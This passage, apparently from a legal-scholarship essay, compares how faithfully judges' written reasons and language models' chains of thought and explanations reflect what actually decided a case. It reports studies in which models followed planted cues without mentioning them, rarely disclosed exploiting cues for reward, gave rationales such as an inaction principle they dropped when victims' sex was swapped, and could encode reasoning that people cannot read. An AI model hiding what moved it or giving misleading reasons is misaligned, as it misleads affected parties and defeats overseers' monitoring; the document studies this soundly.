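Judges who read the disguised decision upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the precedent against the general. The gap between the two defendants was nine points. Either gap could be due to chance. If the defendant made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 6 times in 100, and the corresponding figure for the precedent is about 16 in 100. Spamann and colleagues are more confident about how the two effects compare, because their data are hard to reconcile with the precedent having a much greater effect than an irrelevant fact about the defendant.

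Nine points is much less than 45. The larger study also isn't an independent check on the smaller one, because its 299 judges include 29 of the original American judges. Those 29 had a wide gap, and by a rough calculation the gap among the other 270 was about six points.

Among judges who mentioned the precedent, its effect was ten or eleven points, about twice as large as in the whole sample. This suggests that judges who cite a case are somewhat more likely to have been moved by it, though chance could also account for the result.

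The judges also chose a prison sentence after reading an example that mentioned a randomly chosen term of 10, 25 or 40 years. Higher examples led to longer sentences, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The evidence for anchoring was stronger here than the evidence for sympathy, but it isn't evidence about disclosure, because the judges had submitted their reasons before they saw the example.

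### Precedents that judges use and do not cite

American judges discussed a precedent that had no visible effect on them, but Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) found almost the reverse in China. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* analyses the decisions of 48 judges from Zhejiang Province. Of those who read the disguised acquittal, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who read the two weaker precedents. The judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute, and about two thirds of them opened the precedent first. Only 29% mentioned it in their reasons. The design gave the disguised acquittal to half as many judges as each of the other precedents, so the 60% must be a share of about ten judges.

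These judges had an official reason not to mention earlier cases. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, except for a small set of "guiding cases" that it selects and edits. The wording may allow courts to mention other cases in passing, but as far as Liu and colleagues know, Chinese courts never do. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong, about 62% said that earlier cases had little or no influence on their decisions.

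Practising lawyers know that earlier judgments can sway a judge who does not cite them. One described in a newspaper how she had changed a judge's mind by handing over five earlier judgments, and she advised colleagues to submit theirs within a week of the trial. Because lawyers expect the omission, they can argue about the precedent anyway, so it does less harm than an unsuspected omission would. It still harms the losing party, because if the judge was swayed by a misreading of an earlier case, the judgment will not show the mistake. That defeats the purpose that Lord Justice Henry gave for reasons in *Flannery*.

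The Chinese judges left out the precedent because of a rule about what judgments may contain, not because of prejudice. Judges may legitimately consider precedent, and in most countries they would willingly cite it. Some of the gap between the reasons judges state and the grounds they decide on therefore comes from the conventions of legal writing rather than from judges' psychology.

### How a preference becomes a legal argument

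A judge swayed by an improper influence still needs a legal justification for the result. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments on serving Chinese judges and confirmed that factors outside the law could sway them. The judges justified the biased results by interpreting legal standards and concepts to fit, by finding that a law did or did not apply, by inferring or denying causation and foreseeability, and by drawing different conclusions from the same facts.

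A judge could use any of these techniques in the eviction case. If she wanted the landlord to win, she could hold that fifty-five days' notice substantially complied with a sixty-day rule, or that the statute did not cover this kind of tenancy. She could also find that the missing five days had caused the tenant no loss, or infer from a text message that the tenant had known about the eviction a week before the formal notice arrived. The two judges who acquitted Horvat because he had not contributed enough to the crimes used a similar technique, whatever their motive.

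Liu and Li conclude that detailed reasoning is a poor guarantee of transparency. That seems right for the cases they studied, because a judge with this many techniques can usually write a respectable opinion for either side. But the facts must give the techniques some support, a limit Frank also conceded. If the landlord had given two days' notice, a finding of substantial compliance would have been absurd, and an appeal court would have said so.

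### When sympathy made no difference

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to work on a car accident case, which was closer to what they handle day to day. They announced their design and analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing comparisons because the results look interesting. They varied which state the court sat in, where the accident had happened and the parties lived, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

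Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. In the published abstract, they report "at best weak evidence" that the law did. In the January 2021 version of the paper, they add that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Perhaps those judges felt that an injured person should recover her losses whoever she was. That feeling would not show up as a sympathy effect, because it would operate equally in every version of the case. If a judge moved by this feeling cited a legal rule for full compensation, the rule would not be the reason for the decision.

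The sympathy effect has shrunk from one study to the next, from about 45 points with 32 judges to nine with 299, and then to nothing detectable in the study with an announced design. One reason may be that war crimes arouse stronger feelings than car accidents. The first small study of an effect also often overstates it, because a small sample gives a striking result only when the real effect is large or chance has exaggerated it. The 45-point figure, which critics of judges will want to quote, is probably the least reliable of the three.

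### Reasons that change the decision

The parity argument treats reasons as something judges add after deciding. If so, writing the reasons first should not change the outcome. Zhuang Liu, who also worked on the two Chinese studies above, tested this in a dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), which describes four experiments with 184 Chinese judges. In one of the cases, a poor man was taking his wife to hospital on a motorcycle after her waters had broken when he hit a pedestrian, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the motorcyclist to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons before giving a verdict were more inclined to apply the law as it stood than those who gave their verdict first.

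In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) found a similar result using material designed to make judges dislike a defendant. The material had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding. Making judges wait and deliberate had much the same effect, so the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing. Liu also tested an arrangement in which the judge decides and someone else writes the reasons, as law clerks do for many American judges, and found that it reinforced the bias.

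These results support Lord Justice Henry's claim that having to give reasons concentrates the mind, at least for a judge who thinks about them before deciding. They also limit premise 1, because if writing reasons first changes what a judge decides, then the reasons help produce some judges' decisions. The result on delegation suggests the opposite for courts that let a clerk draft the reasons, and perhaps for courts that let a language model do so, though Liu did not test that.

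Expecting readers may be less effective than writing. In another of the dissertation's experiments, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, and this made no difference. He notes that the prospect may have been too mild to affect anyone. A judge who signs her name and faces an appeal has more at stake.

Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, distinguish a bias, such as disliking a defendant, from a conflict between a formal legal rule and what would be fair in the particular case. Their four pre-registered experiments test whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the rule in such conflicts. A judge who reduces the motorcyclist's damages out of pity might be able to defend this openly as fairness in a legal system that allows it, but nobody could openly defend convicting Vuković because he was unpleasant.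 We should therefore expect judges to be more candid about some influences than about others, and a single disclosure rate for judges would hide this difference.

### How much people know about their own decisions

Judges who leave an influence out of their written reasons may be concealing it or may not know about it. Psychologists have studied the second possibility for decades, mostly with people who are not judges. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, as an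 outsider might, rather than by observing their own thinking.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. When people missed a swap, they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

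More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people reported how they made choices considerably more accurately than the older experiments would suggest. They had people make many choices between options that differed in several features, estimated from those choices how much weight each person gave to each feature, and compared the estimates with the person's own report. The difference from the older results may lie partly in the tasks, since people consciously weigh a product's features but not the position of a pair of stockings. On this view, a judge might report quite accurately how much weight she gave to the statute and the precedent, and still be unaware that Horvat's apology had made the defence brief more convincing.

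However, findings about other people may not apply to judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools on the same kind of case. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, whereas the students' decisions were associated with the law but not with sympathy. The two groups also differed in how they read the documents and in what they wrote. Law students therefore seem to be a poor guide to how judges behave, and shoppers are probably a worse one.

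### Leaving something out and saying something false

The judges' written reasons in these experiments are unfaithful mostly because they leave things out. A judge who writes that the statute does not require specific direction, and says nothing about Vuković's outburst in court, may have written only true sentences. Readers are misled if they assume she has listed everything that influenced her decision.

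A few judges went further and said what their decision rested on. One wrote that he or she had "based my decision largely on the precedent", which is a claim about causes and could be false. Eight judges cited the precedent against the general as a ground for upholding the conviction. If it had changed the minds of all eight, the judges who read the opposite precedent should have upheld the conviction much less often, and they didn't. Most of the eight would therefore probably have reached the same result without it. This doesn't show that they wrote anything untrue. With 14 judges in one group and 18 in the other, the study could have missed a real precedent effect of as much as thirty points. A judge who finds three good arguments for a conviction may also truthfully cite all of them, even though any two would have been enough.

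The judges also wrote much about facts that the researchers never varied. Many cited the general's knowledge of the massacres and the help he gave regardless. Every judge read those facts, so the experiments cannot show whether they affected the decisions, but it would be surprising if they did not. Across the seven countries, 81% of the judges upheld the conviction, and Spamann and colleagues suspect that the gravity of the crimes impressed them.

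If the hidden factor, sympathy, only ever helps the more likeable defendant, a nine-point gap means that about nine judges in a hundred would have decided differently if they had been given the other general. The American figures imply 40 or more in a hundred, but they come from far fewer judges. If some judges are harsher on the more likeable defendant, for example because he apologizes, the true number is higher, because the opposing effects partly cancel out in the average.

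Even nine in a hundred may be too high a figure for ordinary cases. The researchers chose a legal question on which they expected judges to disagree, since an irrelevant detail can only change the decision of a judge who might have decided either way. Liu says his own cases were close, unlike those judges typically encounter. Where the law is clear, judges mostly follow it. Spamann and colleagues point out that every American court has respected the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. But they add that a lower court that refused would expect a higher court to reverse it.

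The laboratory conditions could also have made the reasons look worse than real ones. The American judges wrote 94 words on average, for an imaginary case, without signing their names, and one complained of having no time to study the law in detail. A full judgment leaves more room for both candour and elaborate justification. Real courts also have hidden influences. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia’s Influence on Judges’ Legal Reasoning* (2022) presents evidence that busy judges use Wikipedia to save time researching case law.

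Premise 1 is therefore true of some judgments in close cases, mainly in that they omit an influence the judge could not properly acknowledge or, in China, was not allowed to cite. The experiments don't support Frank's stronger claim that judicial opinions contain nothing resembling the actual process of judging. This makes premise 3 harder to defend, because a model whose stated reasons had no connection with the actual grounds for its decision would be much less faithful than the judges in these experiments.

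## Evidence on language models: what moved them and what they wrote

Premise 3 is the claim that a model's stated reasons depart from its operative grounds no further than a judge's do. In one respect, this is easier to study in models than in judges. A researcher can give a model the same case twice, with one detail changed, and see whether the decision changes, whereas a judge would remember the first hearing. Researchers mostly use three tests. They plant a cue in a question and check whether the model's text mentions it, alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, or change the facts and check whether the new decision fits the old explanation. Most of these experiments use exam questions or short descriptions of people, so applying their results to courts takes some care.

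### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a cue to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, such as the opinion of a supposed expert or worked examples whose answers followed a pattern. The models' answers moved towards the favoured option, but their chains of thought gave other grounds and didn't mention the bias. In the eviction case, the equivalent would be a ruling that followed a clerk's note in the file, with written reasons about the notice period instead.

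Later models write much longer chains of thought because developers train them to reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues planted six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions for two of these models. Young (2026) reports their main results in *Lie to Me*. When a cue had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. When further training led models to exploit cues to earn rewards, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and apparent thoroughness are not evidence that a chain of thought is complete.

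Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. Each model first answered each question without a cue. Young then added a cue that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer, and counted the cue as influential if the model switched to that answer. The five cues that added text were influential in about a third of the runs. A sixth cue, which rearranged the options, rarely had any effect.

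Young classified the chains of thought in two ways. The strict count used another model to classify each one by whether it relied on the cue to reach the answer. The loose count included any with a matching keyword and used a panel of three models to decide the rest.

| Cue favouring the wrong answer | Answers it changed | Disclosure rate, strict count | Disclosure rate, loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
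| The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor supposedly believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question seem to contain the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader supposedly expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone supposedly found it by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The overall disclosure rate was 70% by the strict count, far above the rates Chen and colleagues found. Individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, had a rate of 75% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the gap to more obvious cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

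The two counts differ most for the professor's view. The model mentioned that view in nearly every chain of thought, but gave it as a reason for the answer in only about half. Presumably, in many of the others, it mentioned the view and then argued for the same answer on its merits. A judgment can likewise mention that a party relied on some authority without revealing that the authority settled the matter.

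A court file could easily contain an earlier ruling by the same system or a senior colleague's opinion, which resemble the two cues with the lowest strict disclosure rates. It is unlikely to contain a stolen answer key. The type of cue can matter even more than the table suggests. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 95% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Disclosure rates therefore vary so much that someone could defend or attack premise 3 by choosing which one to present as the rate for "language models".

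### What silence about a cue proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the model. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to look harder at option C, and it finds a sound argument for C. A chain of thought that gives this argument but omits the professor may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The paper also warns that a chain of thought can mention a hint that had no influence, so checking for mentions can mislead in both directions. Its experiments used small models, with three to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

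*Thought Branches* (2025) points out that an unmentioned cue could work in several ways. It could produce an argument so poor that the same model would reject it without the cue. Or it could slightly bias many sentences, so that the effect adds up even though no single sentence is clearly wrong. To tell these apart, *Thought Branches* stops the chain of thought at different points, has the model continue many times from each, and checks where the answers start to shift towards the cue.

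This objection is a good reply to anyone who takes a low disclosure rate as proof that models state falsehoods, but a much weaker reply to a losing party. If the landlord would have won without the clerk's note, he needs to know about the note.

Chance may also make the models look slightly worse than they are. Young ran each version of a question once, at the least random setting, but even then an answer can occasionally change at random. If it changed to the option the cue favoured, Young's method counted the answer as influenced, even though there was no influence for the model to mention.

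### What the final answer leaves out

All the rates so far are for the chain of thought, but the parties would normally read only the final text. Young searched both for words connected with the cue and found them, on average, in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. For DeepSeek-R1, they were 95.5% and 72.5%.

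The evidence is too weak to establish Young's suggestion that the models recognize the cue's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The prompts asked the models to choose one answer but not to explain it, and a reply that only names option B would not mention a professor in any case. A fair test of final explanations would have to ask for them. But the comparison shows that the final text can omit an influence that the chain of thought reveals, so a court that kept only the final text would lose evidence about what moved the model.

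Keeping the chain of thought would not guarantee that anyone could understand it. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that a model's chain of thought can encode reasoning in a form people cannot interpret.

### Cutting and altering the chain of thought

A chain of thought might mention every relevant fact and still have no effect on the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the chains a 175-billion-parameter model wrote for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences. In one experiment, they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

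One of their questions concerned an imaginary population in which 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population have at least four televisions. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written working, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written working clearly affected the answer in this case. If the model had still answered 7.2%, it would probably have reached that answer in some other way.

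The chain of thought mattered more in some subjects than in others. It changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Without a chain of thought, the model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions and 28% of the algebra problems. A smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did on seven of the eight sets. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models tend to rely on the text when a task is hard for them but within their ability. If that is right, a modern model's chain of thought would matter least in the plainest legal cases, because the model could settle them without it.

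Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and reworded it, which barely reduced accuracy. The benefit of the text therefore seemed to come from its content, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing.

These experiments measure reliance, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. If a model decides the eviction case because the notice was short, and then writes that the notice was short, its stated reason is accurate. A model can also follow its chain of thought closely and still be unfaithful, if a hidden cue determined what went into it.

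More recent work raises doubts about the interventions themselves. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that replacing one word of a chain of thought with its opposite changed the answer in 8% of cases, while paraphrasing much of the text changed it in 16%. The likely reason is that the paraphrases did not keep the meaning, since measurements of similarity showed that they had altered the text far more than the one-word mistakes did. The paper therefore interprets such tests as measuring how much an answer depends on the specific wording. Its main claim is that chains of thought become more faithful in languages with fewer training resources, which fits the idea that models rely on the text more when a task is difficult for them.

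### Changing the facts

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted cues are becoming less useful because newer models follow them less often. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. Their alternative is based on the idea that a true account of why a model decided one case should help an observer predict its decision in a similar one.

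In their test, a model receives a patient's details, for instance, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first will answer about another patient, who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without having seen the explanation and once after reading it. The first model then gives its actual answer about the second patient. Mayne and colleagues score the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they deliver:

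(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, it has gained 10 of the 30 points available, so the score is one third. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from real datasets on topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas, which avoids the implausible combinations that can arise when a researcher invents the changes. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37%. The overall conclusion was the same whether the predictors read the final explanation or the chain of thought. This result is more favorable to published reasons than Young's comparison,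 probably because these models had to explain themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

No explanation could get a perfect score, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, predicting its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78%. Its explanations scored 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

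Wang argues that a model meant to explain human decisions could predict a choice correctly and then attach a persuasive story that has no connection with what caused the choice. The argument also applies to evidence like this, which has to rule out that possibility before it can show that an explanation is genuine.

In a check close to the one Wang asks for, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The average score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3 points for the other families. The unrelated model's explanations therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no access to the first model's workings. The remaining tenth is too consistent to be chance, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

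The nine tenths seem more important for premise 3. They suggest that much of what a model writes about its decision is what any competent observer would have written, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson believed about people. These explanations could still be true, because models that learned from similar texts may decide on similar grounds, and one model's explanation could then be true of another.

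Some explanations were also seriously misleading, which the averages don't show. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

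This result is the closest of these to the eviction case. GPT-5.2 cited a rule about inaction that it dropped when the victims would have been women, just as the judge cited a rule about notice that she would have ignored for a tenant she disliked. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

When models predicted a person's income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not. Hidden prejudice therefore probably doesn't explain most of the misleading cases. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts.

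Scores also varied widely by subject, with explanations averaging 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas. Matton's earlier work had likewise found models less faithful on ethical questions. Many legal disputes depend on what was reasonable or fair, so the lower figure may be the better guide to them, though only tests on legal cases could confirm this. Mayne and colleagues also warn that their method measures average performance under ordinary conditions, in which a model has no obvious incentive to misreport. A litigant cares about one decision, and he can infer little from an average about whether the judgment in his own case is misleading.

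### Models deciding legal cases

Most research on "LLM judges" is in computer science, where the phrase usually means a model that grades text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) study "rationalization bias" in these graders. They had models compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software. The summaries stayed the same, but the models saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge. Both the rankings and the explanations moved towards the labels. Because an explanation can change to suit a label even when the ranking doesn't, they also devised a measure of that shift. Graders were much less sensitive to labels when they had to write down their evidence before choosing. This resembles Liu's finding that judges who wrote their reasons first were less open to bias, but ranking summaries is very different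 from deciding a case about someone's home.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide legal disputes. They took 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one judge had dissented. They reasoned that if senior judges disagreed, competent lawyers could support either side. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote short arguments for both parties. Then 20 other set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, received the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, with instructions to reason step by step and name the winner.

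The advocates' sides were assigned at random, so a decider that ignored the quality of advocacy would have ruled for each advocate about half the time. All 20 deciders favored the stronger advocate, which won between 58% and about 70% of cases across all pairings, depending on the decider. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90%.

This is not necessarily a defect in the models' reasons. Parties hire good lawyers because judges can be persuaded, and a judgment that adopts the winning argument gives at least part of what moved the decider. But it is hard to tell whether the content or the style was persuasive. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case and had them argue against the same model without the summary. The informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin, so content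 made some difference. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed with the models about which advocate was best, but not about which was worst. The models may therefore have responded to qualities that the graduates did not consider important. If fluency decided a ruling and the judgment cited only the legal point, the judgment would be incomplete, and no reader could tell.

The order of the arguments is a clearer case of improper influence. Suttle and Lillis reran the cases between the strongest and weakest advocates with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Eight of the 20 set-ups systematically favoured one position, either first or second. The others had no significant overall preference, but many of their individual rulings still changed.

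Some of these changes are probably ordinary inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest figure, gave its usual ruling about 90% of the time when it decided the cases without any arguments. Two runs of a model that is 90% consistent can disagree in up to 18% of cases by chance, so the 11% of its rulings that changed may have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual ruling at least 95% of the time, so chance would produce disagreement in fewer than 10% of cases, but 16% to 18% of its rulings changed. Order does seem to have affected that model and several others.

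Suttle and Lillis did not examine whether the models' written reasons mentioned any of these influences, so their study provides no disclosure rate. They did notice that the models occasionally named a winner who contradicted the reasoning they had just given. A losing party could at least spot that contradiction and appeal, but an effect of argument order would leave no such trace. This lends some support to Hill's worry that machines may go wrong in ways that lawyers have not learned to expect. It would be evidence of a difference between machines and judges only if judges were less sensitive to order and advocacy. Suttle and Lillis tested no judges, and they call for research that compares the models with senior lawyers and judges.

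## Comparing the two gaps

Experiments on judges mostly report how far a factor changed the outcome, while experiments on models often report how frequently the model's text mentioned it. A fair test of premise 3 needs both measurements for both judges and models, preferably on the same case.

### A measure of silent influence

Let E be the change in the rate of some outcome when researchers vary an improper factor and leave the rest of the file alone. Let D be the disclosure rate. The factor's *silent influence* is then

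E × (1 − D)

This is roughly the share of all decisions that the factor changed without any mention in the stated reasons.

For the American judges who decided the general's appeal, E was about 0.45. D was zero, because no judge wrote that the general's character had helped or hurt him. The silent influence of his character was therefore about 0.45, meaning that about 45 appeals in a hundred would have gone the other way with the other general, and nobody could have learned this from the judgments.

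An invented model might have an E of 0.10 and a D of 0.25, the rate Chen and colleagues found for one Claude model with planted cues. In a hundred cases, sympathy would change ten of its rulings and appear in the reasons for two or three of those. That leaves a silent influence of 0.075, a sixth of the judges' figure. A second invented model would have the same silent influence if sympathy changed its rulings as often as it changed the judges', but appeared in the reasons for five out of six of those rulings.

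| Decider | E | D | Silent influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judges, war-crimes appeal | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Judges in seven countries, if none disclosed it | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Invented model that sympathy seldom moves | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Invented model that usually discloses | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.075 |

The first invented model does well only because sympathy rarely matters to it. When sympathy does matter, its reasons are usually misleading. Premise 3 could mean either that a model's reasons must be as candid as a judge's when there is something to disclose, or that they must mislead no more parties overall. A model can meet the first standard but not the second. Suppose sympathy swayed 2% of a court's rulings and the judges never mentioned it. The court's silent influence would be 0.02. If sympathy swayed a model in 30% of cases and its reasons mentioned this four times in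 five, the model would be far more candid, but its silent influence would be 0.06, three times the court's.

With the seven-country estimate in the second row of the table, the judges' figure falls from 0.45 to 0.09, which is hardly different from either model's. It would be about zero with the car accident case, in which Klerman and Spamann found no sympathy effect. So the first invented model is six times better than judges, about as good, or worse, depending on which experiment is used.

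The measure also has technical limits. Opposing effects cancel out in E, and D is hard to determine for judges unless it is zero. Suppose a factor changed 45% of decisions, and 10% of judgments acknowledged it. At most ten of every 45 influenced judges were candid, so the silent influence is at least 0.35. It could be as high as 0.45 if the judges who acknowledged the factor would have decided the same way without it. The measure also covers only the factors that somebody thought to vary.

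### GPT-4o and the general's appeal

Researchers have tested the effect of sympathy on both human judges and a language model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal, with the same variations in the general's character and the precedent. They compared its decisions with those of the 31 federal judges in the original American experiment (Spamann and Klöhn first counted 32). The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the general's character did not, the reverse of the result for the judges. GPT-4o's E for sympathy was therefore close to zero in this case, and so was its silent influence, whatever reasons it wrote. This result helps defenders of premise 3 more than any other evidence so far.

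GPT-4o decided much as the 91 law students did in Spamann and Klöhn's later comparison. If a student wrote that the precedent settled the appeal, that reason would quite likely be faithful, since changing the precedent changed what students decided. The same would hold if GPT-4o wrote it. The reason would be more doubtful coming from a judge, since changing the precedent had no visible effect on judges' decisions.

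Posner's explanation for the model's behaviour is that AI learns the law's "official story", meaning the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, and has no access to the motives behind it. He gave it in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Judges have written thousands of opinions that present the law as deciding the case, whether or not it did. If Posner is right, a model that learned from those opinions may have learned to decide in the way they describe. The same written reasons could then accurately explain a model's decision but not a judge's.

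Posner doesn't draw this conclusion. He listed the unreliability of machine explanations among the main obstacles to replacing judges, and said "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". GPT-4o's record on the appeal is compatible with his doubt. The case file came from a real and much discussed appeal, so the model's training data may have included the legal controversy, which could have influenced how it read the precedent. If so, a judgment that cited only the precedent would be plausible but would omit part of what led to the decision.

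Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by rewording its instructions. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" and the October 2025 version reports none. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that a language model drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. One of the American judges also mentioned Horvat's remorse and dismissed it. GPT-4o's dismissal looks truthful, because the facts made no difference to its decisions, but nobody can tell whether the judge's was.

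### GPT-5 and the car accident

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tests a newer model, GPT-5, on Klerman and Spamann's car accident case, which 61 federal judges had decided. The fullest press account is a French article, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. The case turns on which state's law governs the claim. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. A Wyoming court must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this standard to require the law of the parties' shared home state.

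GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, which quotes Posner and Saran's summary of their results. The difference between GPT-5 and the judges was statistically significant in both states' courts. However, in two of the eight versions of the case, both set in Wyoming, every judge also chose correctly. Sympathy for one party had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5.

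The other 48% are not necessarily errors. As the article notes, Klerman and Spamann had acknowledged that their design cannot separate the effect of a loose standard from a preference for a particular answer. The Wyoming rule always points to the place of the accident and the South Dakota standard always points to the parties' home, so a judge who simply preferred one of those answers would seem to follow the law in one court and defy it in the other. Judges may also have used the discretion a standard gives them to avoid a result they thought unjust. Posner and Saran consider this a strength of human judging.

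Even if they are right about that, a judge who departs from the usual answer for good reasons can still tell the loser what those reasons were. The American judges who went easier on Horvat did not write that his regret was a good reason to do so. Whether sympathy should influence a judge is therefore a separate question from whether the judgment should disclose that influence.

The car accident results matter less for premise 3 than the headline suggests. Sympathy, the only improper factor in the design, moved neither decider, so its silent influence on both is about zero. Something other than the law as Klerman and Spamann understood it influenced many of the judges, but the experiment cannot identify it. Holste and Spamann (2025) warn in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that when a large part of judges' behaviour remains unexplained, the cause could be law or something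 else, so researchers have to test for both directly.

GPT-5's perfect score is some evidence about its operative grounds, because its answer changed with the court and the place of the accident exactly as the law requires. If it wrote that Wyoming applies the law of the place of the accident, and that this accident happened in Kansas, it named facts that determined its answer. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a single correct ruling, which could have almost any cause.

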